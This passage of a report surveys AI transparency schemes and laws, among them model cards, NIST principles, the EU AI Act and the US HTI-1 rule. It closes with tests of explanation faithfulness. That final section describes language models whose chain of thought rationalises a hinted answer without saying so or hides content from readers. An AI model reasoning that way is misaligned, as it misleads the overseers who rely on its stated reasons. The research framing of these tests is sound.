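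*Model reporting* covers model cards and any other description of a model, such as a help page. A card for a smile detector can state what goes in and what comes out, but this is hard to specify for a chatbot. Developers often give sample conversations instead, and Liao and Vaughan warn that a few flattering samples can mislead people. Several parties may also change the model in turn. For example, a developer trains it, a hospital adds instructions, and a patient steers it with each message. Liao and Vaughan found little or no research on what these parties should tell one another. They recommend interactive reports that let deployers try the model on their own material, because no developer can foresee every use. They also want developers to describe how they shaped the model's behaviour after its initial training, including any written rules they used, so that the public and regulators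 can examine them.

*Publishing evaluation results* gets its own heading, although model cards contain such results, because it is unclear what to test in a language model and where to test it. Developers building a search engine on a language model want scores for the bare model before they begin, but those scores may be irrelevant to an auditor judging the finished search engine. Only tests with people using the product can establish whether it helps them.

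*Providing explanations* is harder for language models than for most systems, even though a chatbot will readily answer when asked why. Liao and Vaughan reproduce a test of an early version of GPT-4, which translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun. It explained that the masculine was usually the default, and then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default was feminine. In a new session it used a masculine noun for "teacher" too, and explained that the masculine was the default. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but they contradict each other. Liao and Vaughan ask that an explanation be faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for what that person wants to do. The first two requirements correspond to two of NIST's principles. The third is a sensible addition, because a clear and accurate account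 of why a chatbot recommended a drug is little help to a patient who wants to know whether it is safe with the tablets they already take.

*Communicating uncertainty* raises the question of what the uncertainty is about. The probabilities a language model assigns to words are not the probability that a statement is true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" 35% and "The capital is Paris" 25%. No wording reaches 50%, but the model has put all its probability on the same correct answer. In a study with 30 programmers, Vaughan, Liao and other researchers compared two ways of highlighting doubtful parts of code suggested by a language model. Highlighting the fragments to which the model gave the lowest probability brought little benefit, but highlighting those that programmers were most likely to change helped them work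 faster.

A chatbot can also express uncertainty by hedging or refusing to answer. But Liao and Vaughan note that chatbots often refuse for safety reasons, so a user can't assume that a refusal is a sign of uncertainty.

These four approaches form a research agenda, so a developer cannot comply with or breach them. Liao and Vaughan also discuss change over time, which most lists leave out. Updating a model may change the behaviour of every product built on it, including products whose documentation has not changed.

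### Official frameworks, technical standards and a scheme for companies

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, reduces disclosure to three questions. Transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what it means for the user. For a refused loan, the answers might be that an automated score fell below the pass mark, that a formula calculated the score from income and debt, and that the applicant owed too much for their income. The three questions are easy to remember, but they don't cover whether the system should have answered at all.

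Elsewhere, the framework recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and that the system be able to fail safely, particularly if someone makes it operate beyond those limits. These recommendations close a gap in NIST's 2021 report by also covering systems that have nothing to explain, such as a letter-sorting machine. However, NIST again gives no threshold for when a system has reached its limits.

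IEEE 7001, a technical standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A user manual meets one of the low levels for users, while a higher level requires that users can ask the system why it has just done something. A manufacturer could therefore reach level 4 for investigators but only level 1 for users, a difference that a single pass mark would not show. Another standard, ISO/IEC 12792, is a taxonomy. It gives organisations common names for the kinds of information they might disclose about a system, its context, its models and its data, but doesn't specify how much to disclose.

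Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, published draft recommendations in 2026 for disclosure about a whole company. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe them as a guide to the AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities that companies should include in financial, sustainability and other public reports.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Main audience | When | Pass-or-fail or graded | Knowledge limits |
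| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's four principles | Output or system | Whoever receives the explanation | Before use or with the output | Worded as pass-or-fail, but with no test | Duty to abstain |
| NIST's risk framework | System | Organisations that build or use AI | Throughout the system's life | Neither | Written caveat, and safe failure |
| Six explanation types | Output and system | People affected by a decision | Impact before the decision, most others after it | Neither; the organisation selects | Error rates and uncertainty, but no type of their own |
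| Model card | Model | Developers, deployers and policymakers | Before use, with each release | Neither | Written caveat |
| SAT model | Output (an agent's actions) | The agent's operator | During use | Neither; the levels are not grades | Live confidence statement |
| Intent communication | Output (an agent's actions) | People who work with the agent | During use | Levels, but no pass mark | Not one of the three dimensions |
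| Four approaches for language models | Model, system and output | Everyone from developers to affected people | Before and during use | Neither | Live confidence statement, sometimes a refusal |
| IEEE 7001 | System | Five groups, each with its own scale | Before, during and after use | Graded from 0 to 5 | No scale of their own |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | System, model and data | Anyone with an interest in the system | Mostly before use | Neither | Written caveat |
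| Partnership on AI's draft | Company | Investors and other readers of company reports | In regular reports | Neither | Company risks rather than a system's limits |

Only NIST's four principles include a duty to abstain, and they come from a report with no legal force. This is probably because caveats, confidence statements and abstention place different burdens on developers. A developer only has to write a caveat once. A live confidence statement needs engineering work and is misleading unless the system is calibrated. Abstention sometimes leaves customers without an answer from a product they have paid for.

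The lack of pass marks is easier to defend. A developer can check whether a card has nine sections, but whether an explanation is good enough depends on the reader. Without a pass mark, though, a developer can adopt almost any of these schemes and never find out that it has failed.

### What a refused applicant would receive

Suppose a freelance illustrator applies to a bank for a loan of £8,000. The bank's model, bought from a software company, rejects her application because no income reached her account for three months. A publisher had paid her for a whole book in one sum just before those three months. The software company trained and tested the model only on people with monthly salaries, for whom three months without income usually mean a lost job.

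If the bank followed the four principles that Phillips and colleagues set out for NIST, its letter would give her a reason that she could understand and that actually caused the refusal: "We found no income in March, April or May." The principles would not require the letter to name anyone who could review the decision, list the data or give an error rate. But a system that satisfied the knowledge limits principle would have detected that a freelancer fell outside the conditions it was designed for, and passed her application to a member of staff instead of refusing it.

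If the bank used all six types, she would receive much more:

- *Rationale*: the model found three months without income.
- *Responsibility*: the lending team developed the process with an outside supplier, and will review the decision if she asks.
- *Data*: the bank used six months of transactions from her current account, and did not look at her tax returns.
- *Fairness*: applicants with the same transactions got the same result whatever their sex or ethnicity.
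- *Safety and performance*: the model was right in 88% of tests.
- *Impact*: she can apply again, and the bank told her before she applied what a refusal would mean.

This is the best of the three for challenging the decision, because she knows the bank ignored her tax returns and who to send them to. The letter still omits the most important fact, which is that the model wasn't designed for people like her. The 88% comes from tests on salaried employees, so it doesn't help her. The bank could also have decided she didn't need all six types of explanation and left out the data explanation, which gives her the best argument.

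The model card would contain the fact that would win her appeal and is missing from the letter she has to appeal against. Under intended use, the software company would have written that the model was for salaried applicants and listed the self-employed as out of scope. If it had tested several groups of employees, the card would also give error rates for each. But the card was written for the bank to read before it switched the model on. It has nothing about her application, her data or her right to a review, and she may never learn that it exists.

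### Fixed lists or a choice for each reader

The illustrator's case supports the objection that no single list can serve everyone. Liao and Vaughan describe three people who need different things from a language model: a programmer looking for product ideas, a novelist using it to edit a book, and a public figure worried about how an AI search engine describes their life. A list long enough for all three would make it hard for each of them to find what they need. It could also shift responsibility onto readers, since a developer could claim that it had warned them somewhere in the list.

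In September 2026, Allison-Hope and Wallace proposed that a company first decide whom a report is for and what decision it should inform, and then include whatever is material. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably affect what the main readers decide. A system's benchmark scores may be material to researchers or customers but are unlikely to mean much to an investor, who might care more about who on the board is responsible for risk. Both writers disclose an interest in the proposal, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client.

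Another objection to fixed lists is that people fill them in without thinking. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use a checklist to train engineers and reviewers. They respond to critics who argue that ethical judgement depends on context and that ticking every box can create a false impression of compliance. They treat the list as a set of reminders, and trainees discuss the questions in groups, add their own and concentrate on the most serious problems. This works for a private discussion, where leaving out a question misleads nobody, but it is less convincing for public disclosure because outsiders see only what the developer chose to include.

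The main argument for fixed lists is that they make it easier to compare developers. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that if model cards became standard, buyers could use them to compare models. Researchers can also score companies against a common list, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. Allison-Hope and Wallace accept much of this argument. They ask companies to use standardised topics and formats, keep their methods the same from year to year, and publish on a regular schedule. But they would have a separate list for each audience and choose what goes on it by materiality.

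Two model cards can use the same headings and still not allow a fair comparison. Suppose two lending models each fail to spot 5% of the borrowers who will default, but one wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers and the other refuses 30%. If both developers report only the 5%, their cards look equally good. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing all the main error rates for a classifier, but they leave the choice of metrics and test data to the developer. A bank comparing the two models would need both developers to run the same tests on similar applicants.

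A more serious weakness of selection by materiality is that the company decides what is material. A lender might sincerely consider its model's results for freelancers immaterial because few freelancers apply, and a less scrupulous lender could use the same reason to hide them. Readers can't object to an omission they don't know about. A fixed list at least makes the omission visible, so a buyer who sees "self-employed applicants: not tested" can ask why.

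It seems best to combine the two by giving deployers and regulators, who have to compare systems, a short fixed list, and giving each user or affected person a selection from it. The fixed list should include knowledge limits even if a developer thinks they are immaterial. A developer that has never tested its model on freelancers does not know how often the model is wrong about them, so it cannot judge whether they would want to be told.

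## What laws and official rules require developers to disclose

A software company can ignore NIST's principles, or leave half a model card blank, without breaking any law. Governments have made some of these disclosures compulsory, but each rule covers only certain systems and certain readers. The freelance illustrator whom the lending model refused most needed to know that the model's developer had tested it only on people with monthly salaries. It helps to ask whether each law would have made the developer write that down, and who would then have read it.

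### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses in its Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in certain products that older EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, lists what the instructions have to contain:

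| Item | Contents | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Developer's name and contact details | None |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | "known and foreseeable" |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable" |
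| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific people or groups | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" |
| (c) | Changes that the developer has planned in advance | "if any" |
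| (d) | Measures for human oversight | None |
| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | None |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "where relevant" |

Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers, so a company can't write them only for its own engineers. NIST leaves the choice of audience to the developer. On other points, Article 13 is looser than the voluntary schemes. The main purpose of a model card is to report error rates for different groups, but Article 13 requires these only "when appropriate", which the developer is the first to judge. Item (b)(iv) requires a description of any explanations the system can give, but it doesn't require the system to give any or specify how closely they must match what the system did.

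Item (b)(ii) is the nearest equivalent to NIST's knowledge limits principle. Suppose the illustrator's bank were in Dublin. If the software company knew that its model was less accurate for people with irregular incomes, it would have to tell the bank. If it had never tested the model on freelancers, its duty would be less clear. Item (b)(ii) covers circumstances that are "known and foreseeable", whereas (b)(iii) covers those that are "known or foreseeable". On a literal reading, a developer that could have foreseen the problem but never looked for it has nothing to report under (b)(ii). A regulator might read "and" less strictly, and a wrongful refusal of credit might fall under (b)(iii) anyway. Requiring developers to list the groups and conditions they had not tested would have been simpler.

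Article 13 also requires only a warning. The bank would learn that the model was unreliable for freelancers but could keep using it to score them. The illustrator would not see the instructions. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation should include her three months without income, but probably not the model's error rate for people like her.

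An official checking compliance would find documents easier to inspect than a system's behaviour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sets out practical checks based on the Act's requirements, divided into controls, which examine documents and procedures, and tests, which measure what a system does. Six of the eight transparency checks are controls, including the one for whether the developer has disclosed the system's limitations. An assessor could therefore confirm that a list of limitations exists without finding out whether it is right. The checks most relevant to knowledge limits come under robustness. One tests whether a system's confidence scores match its performance, and another whether anyone monitors the incoming data for changes.

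None of the Article 13 duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the technical standards, which have been a major difficulty for companies trying to comply. Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could buy a lending model in November 2027 and use it for years without receiving Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

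### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

While Article 13 covers disclosure to deployers, Article 50 requires a much shorter disclosure to everyone else, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under its first paragraph, developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Developers don't have to give notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

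Other paragraphs require developers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form so that other software can detect it. Orrick notes that developers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to do this. Deployers must disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated or manipulated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the summary of the Commission's guidance in the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, reviewers should know the subject and examine the substance, and correcting the spelling is not enough. The group also proposes a label that web authors could attach to single elements of a page, so that an AI-written summary beside a reporter's article could carry its own notice.

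People need to know that they are talking to a chatbot before they can ask how reliable it is, so this duty comes first. But the notice alone tells them very little. Two hospital chatbots, one wrong in 1% of urgent cases and the other in 20%, would satisfy Article 50 with the same sentence. The duty to give notice of an interaction also doesn't cover people whom a system affects without talking to them, such as the illustrator, who never interacted with the lending model. Article 26 fills that gap for Annex III systems by requiring deployers to tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them, but the Omnibus postponed this duty, among others.

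### What developers of general-purpose models must document

A hospital or software firm that builds a system on another company's model can't describe the system's limits well unless that company describes the limits of the model. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

Developers can sign a voluntary code to help show that they follow these rules, though signing does not conclusively prove that they comply with the Act. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to document each model, update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions of it for ten years after the model's release. It exempts most free and open-source models, unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risk under the Act.

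The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies the recipients of each piece of information. Developers must give downstream developers their share without waiting to be asked. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, has to request its share. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office and sometimes receive less precise figures. The main fields are as follows:

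| Information | Downstream developers | National authorities | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of system the model suits, or doesn't suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | Range | Range | Figure |
| Types of training data and broad categories of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
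| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the main design choices in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computation used for training | No | Order of magnitude | More precise figure |
| Energy used for training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known limitations | No field | No field | No field |
| Error rates | No field | No field | No field |
| Training cutoff | No field | No field | No field |

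The form recommends 400 words on the training process and another 400 on measures to detect unsuitable data, such as illegal images. It has no field for what the model gets wrong. Developers may list the kinds of system that the model should not be part of, but they can list suitable systems instead. They have the same choice between intended and restricted uses. A developer could therefore fill in every field without telling customers anything about the model's limits.

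This problem is worse because different recipients get different information. Suppose a Finnish company is building a chatbot for hospitals on an American model. It would want to know how much of the training data was medical, how much was in Finnish and whether any of it described Finnish healthcare. The form has a field for these characteristics of the training, testing and validation data, but the developer provides that information only to the authorities, on request. The company learns the model's maximum input size and that the data came partly from "web crawling".

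The company can, however, ask for more. The code commits model developers to provide further information that downstream developers need for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model in their own system. Model developers should provide it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and may protect trade secrets. There is a reasonable case for handling limits this way, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for one list to cover. An answer about Finnish drug names may help the company more than ten pages of general caveats.

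The weakness is that the company has to know what to ask. It might not suspect that the model handles Finnish well in conversation but confuses Finnish units of dosage, and the form has no field where a developer that had found this in testing could report it. A small customer may also be reluctant to press a supplier on which its whole product depends. A compulsory field for known limitations, and another for important uses the developer has not tested, would take little effort and would help the company decide what to ask.

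The Act requires more information about the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. Their technical documentation must include evaluation results and the methods for identifying limitations, which the code covers in a separate chapter on safety and security. The AI Office can therefore obtain some of the information missing from the form, but the hospital company has no general right to see these documents.

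### Summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires similar disclosure from developers of generative AI systems. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories in the California law, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

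Both summaries can also help users estimate a model's training cutoff, although lawmakers were mostly thinking of copyright and privacy. In the Commission's template, developers give the latest month in which they acquired or collected training data. Under AB 2013, they give the period during which they collected their data and say whether collection is continuing. A user could treat that month, or the end of that period, as the latest possible cutoff, because a model cannot have learned from its training data about anything that happened after collection stopped.

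The date is less helpful for judging how much a model knows about the months just before it, because training data covers those months thinly. Neither the template nor the California law requires a separate "reliable-knowledge" cutoff like the one Anthropic gives. If the model is part of a product that searches the web, a reader of the summary might also think the product is more out of date than it is.

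Orr also criticizes the early summaries for being vague. OpenAI's statement for California lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe almost any large language model. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. Orr points out that developers have a reason to be vague, because a detailed list could help people suing them over copyright. xAI argues that the California law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

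Orr thinks more detail would not be enough, because a list of contents leaves out the decisions that produced them. AI companies run crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and nobody outside knows how these find new pages or choose which to visit first. Orr cites research in which such choices led crawlers to collect too many older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a messy process look orderly. Readers then can't tell where the developer might have chosen differently, or what they could have objected to.

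This criticism is persuasive for Orr's purpose of holding companies to account. A photographer who wants to contest the use of her pictures needs to know who decided they could be used, and why. But to judge the limits of what a system knows, the Finnish hospital company would gain more from knowing what share of the training data is Finnish medical text than from an honest account of how that share came about. For this purpose, the vagueness of the summaries is the more serious fault, and rules that require more detail could fix it.

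The EU has asked for some of the reasoning that Orr wants. Its Model Documentation Form has fields for how the developer selected its data and why it made its main design choices. The answers do not go to downstream developers or the public, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing them. Even published reasons might not be candid, because a developer can tidy them up just as it can tidy up an account of what it did.

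### Model cards in American hospital software

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but for almost two years it has had a rule on disclosing the limits of what a system knows that is more specific than any in force in Europe. The rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that holds these records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

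Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required developers of certified software that offers predictive tools to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, a set that ONC and others call an AI model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the attributes as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for monitoring it. One group, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and populations in which users should be wary of applying the tool. A similar rule for lending software would have included a place for the warning about freelancers.

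In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes. Its summary of the proposed rule, known as HTI-5, is titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* and lists 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, though Reed Smith, a law firm, noted that certified software would still have to support predictive tools.

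ONC gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) set out and disputed in a letter from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta:

- *Use*: most clinicians lack the time or technical background for source attributes, and no public evidence showed that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one.
- *Benefit*: no published research showed that the requirement had improved how healthcare organisations evaluate or use AI.
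- *Even treatment*: other technology companies sold similar health AI without facing the same oversight.
- *Innovation*: removing the burden would encourage developers to build more.

Bonta replied that his office had heard otherwise about use. In 2022 it began asking California hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they buy. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 member responses it collected in March 2025 rated transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

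This evidence shows that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't show that they used the labels they had, which was ONC's point. But ONC's evidence was an absence of studies, and it proposed to end the requirement less than twelve months after it took effect, which hardly gave researchers time to run a study and publish it. ONC also looked for the wrong readers. The committee that decides whether a hospital should switch on a sepsis alert might well read all 31 attributes, even though a nurse who sees the alert during a shift won't open the page. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public comments on the proposal made this argument and that a large majority opposed the removal.

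Bonta's letter describes a case where such a committee could have helped. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that a widely used algorithm was much less likely to recommend Black patients than white patients for extra care. The tool used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, but less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. A label could have stated that the tool predicted costs, and an alert reader might have asked whether cost was the same as need. The label would not have measured the bias, because that required researchers with access to patient data.

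On even treatment, Bonta argued that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies. The developers still had a fair complaint, since a hospital could install one company's tool without a model card beside another company's tool with one. Extending the requirement to other companies would also have answered that complaint, although ONC has limited authority over companies outside its certification programme. On innovation, Bonta replied that hospitals would still have work to do without model cards, because they have their own duties. Federal anti-discrimination rules require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and model cards supplied some of that information. He conceded that some providers might find the cards hard to use, but thought ONC should improve them rather than abandon them.

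GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, confirms that ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove, but it kept its plan to drop the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the display of source attributes, along with the duties to manage a tool's risks and keep the attributes up to date.

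The saving in Pennic's headline needs some unpacking. ONC expects the whole rule to save $108.1 million a year, indefinitely. At a discount rate of 7%, which makes money saved later count for less, the value today is

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

or roughly the figure in the headline. Most of the deleted criteria have nothing to do with AI, so this is not the price of the model cards.

Nonalgorithmic reports that in the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. Many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so those tools are left with only the anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can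 probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with only one possible supplier may have to accept that supplier's terms.

Nonalgorithmic also describes records from WISeR, a pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Even a complete label could not have included these figures if it was written before the tool was used on real cases. Nonalgorithmic adds that the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials, and argues that labels were meant to reveal facts like this.

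### Federal contracts and state laws

The US government also sets terms as a customer. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Unlike a model card or Article 13 instructions, this disclosure appears in the model's individual answers.

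The clause on uncertainty applies only when reliable information is itself incomplete or inconsistent, though. Reliable information about whether a new drug is safe in pregnancy may be incomplete for everybody, and a model should then say so. Reliable information about Kalai's birthday is complete and consistent, but DeepSeek-V3 didn't have it. Read literally, the clause would not have required the model to say so, although its wrong guesses would have violated the requirement to be truthful. NIST's principle handles this case better because it refers to the system's confidence in its output, regardless of the state of the evidence.

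Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025, sets purchasing rules to carry out the order. Agencies must obtain from the seller an acceptable use policy, cards describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles. Companies may also give these documents to customers outside government, since sharing a model card they have already written is easy. But nothing requires them to do so, and the memorandum gives the public no right to the documents.

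State laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish certain information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computation used in training. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and what they found. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

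The list of supported languages and the restrictions on use could alert a reader to some of a model's limits. Otherwise these reports concern dangers to the public, so they are more useful to a regulator or a journalist than to a patient. A developer could describe in detail how it tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons without mentioning how often the model misstates the dose of a common painkiller.

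### Who receives the warnings

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it covers of knowledge limits | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Users and readers | Nothing | In force |
| Model Documentation Form | Downstream developers; regulators on request | No field, but downstream developers may ask | In use by developers that signed the code |
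| EU training-data summary | The public | Latest date of data collection | In force |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | Period of data collection | In force; xAI is appealing |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Hospital staff | Risks, limits, out-of-scope uses and performance | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Federal agencies and their staff | Uncertainty in answers, where evidence is incomplete or contradictory | In force |
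| California's SB 53 | The public | Supported languages and restrictions on use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state | Mainly severe risks | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 13 and HTI-1, the two rules that cover knowledge limits in most detail, both direct the information to professionals. This is a sensible start because a bank or hospital can refuse to buy a model or avoid using it for the cases it handles badly. However, the illustrator and the patient must rely on someone else to read the information. HTI-1's requirement also lapses on 28 December 2026, nearly a year before the first Article 13 duties begin, and those duties will protect people in Europe, not the United States.

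Only the executive order requires anything like a statement of uncertainty with each answer, and it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. None of the rules requires a system to decline cases it was not designed for. Lawmakers may have been wise not to require this before there is a reliable way to measure whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

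## Tests of whether an explanation reflects what the system did

Researchers usually call the accuracy of an explanation its faithfulness. To test it, someone has to find out what affected the system's output and compare that with the stated reason. Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to check that a system's explanations are accurate.

### Classifiers and the deletion test

Testers can learn what affects a classifier by changing its input. Phillips and colleagues outline two widely used tools that build explanations this way. One of them, LIME, explains a single decision by submitting many altered versions of the input and fitting a simple formula to the results. For a photograph of a cardinal in the snow, it would black out different patches and record how the classifier's score changed. The formula's weights indicate which patches mattered in this photograph, but they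 may not hold for others.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who have cooperated. The players are the features of the input, and each feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the classifier mistakes the cardinal for another species, and its score for that species depends on what is visible:

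| Visible | Score for the wrong species |
| --- | --- |
| Neither snow nor beak | 20% |
| Beak only | 30% |
| Snow only | 70% |
| Both | 90% |

Adding the snow raises the score by 50 points if the beak is hidden and by 60 if it is visible, so the snow's share is the average, 55. Adding the beak raises the score by 10 points without the snow and by 20 with it, so the beak's share is 15. The shares add up to 70 points, the whole difference between 20% and 90%.

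The deletion test checks an explanation by removing the features it lists as important and seeing whether the output changes. If painting over the snow cut the score from 90% to 30%, but painting over the beak cut it only to 70%, an explanation that ranked the beak first would fail. Samek and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues review, gradually deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how the score changed.

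However, a photograph with pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the score might fall because the picture looks strange. To address this, Hooker and colleagues deleted the important pixels, retrained the classifier on the altered pictures and then measured its accuracy. But the retrained classifier is a different one, and it may learn to use the beak where the original used the snow.

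A test that deletes one input at a time can miss a cause when another input is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a lending model refuses anyone with three months of no income and also refuses anyone with a very low balance. If an applicant has both problems, deleting either one leaves the refusal in place, even though each is enough to cause it. A developer who knows how explanation tools query a system can also build a system that makes them produce misleading explanations.

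### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A language model's explanation is usually text that the model generates, either before the answer or when a user asks for reasons afterwards. Researchers call the text before the answer a chain of thought. The model reads this text back as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, but nothing guarantees that it describes everything that did. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be inaccurate, each of which needs its own test:

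- *Rationalisation*: the model has in effect settled on an answer already, and the text justifies it. Testers plant something that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- *Scaffolding*: the model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. Testers cut or corrupt the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
- *Hidden content*: the choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader would miss. Testers paraphrase the text and see whether performance falls.

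Cutting the text is similar to the deletion test for photographs. The check for rationalisation, which researchers usually run with hints, has produced most of the published figures.

### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
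4. Count how many of these have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = (influenced cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced cases)

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 four-option questions, then repeats them with a hint saying that a professor favours a particular wrong option, one the model did not choose the first time. On the second run, the model keeps its answer to 140 questions, switches to the professor's option on 50 and switches to one of the other two options on 10. Its reasoning acknowledges the professor in 20 of the 50 switches to the professor's option, so the acknowledgement rate is 20/50, or 40%. The 140 unchanged answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

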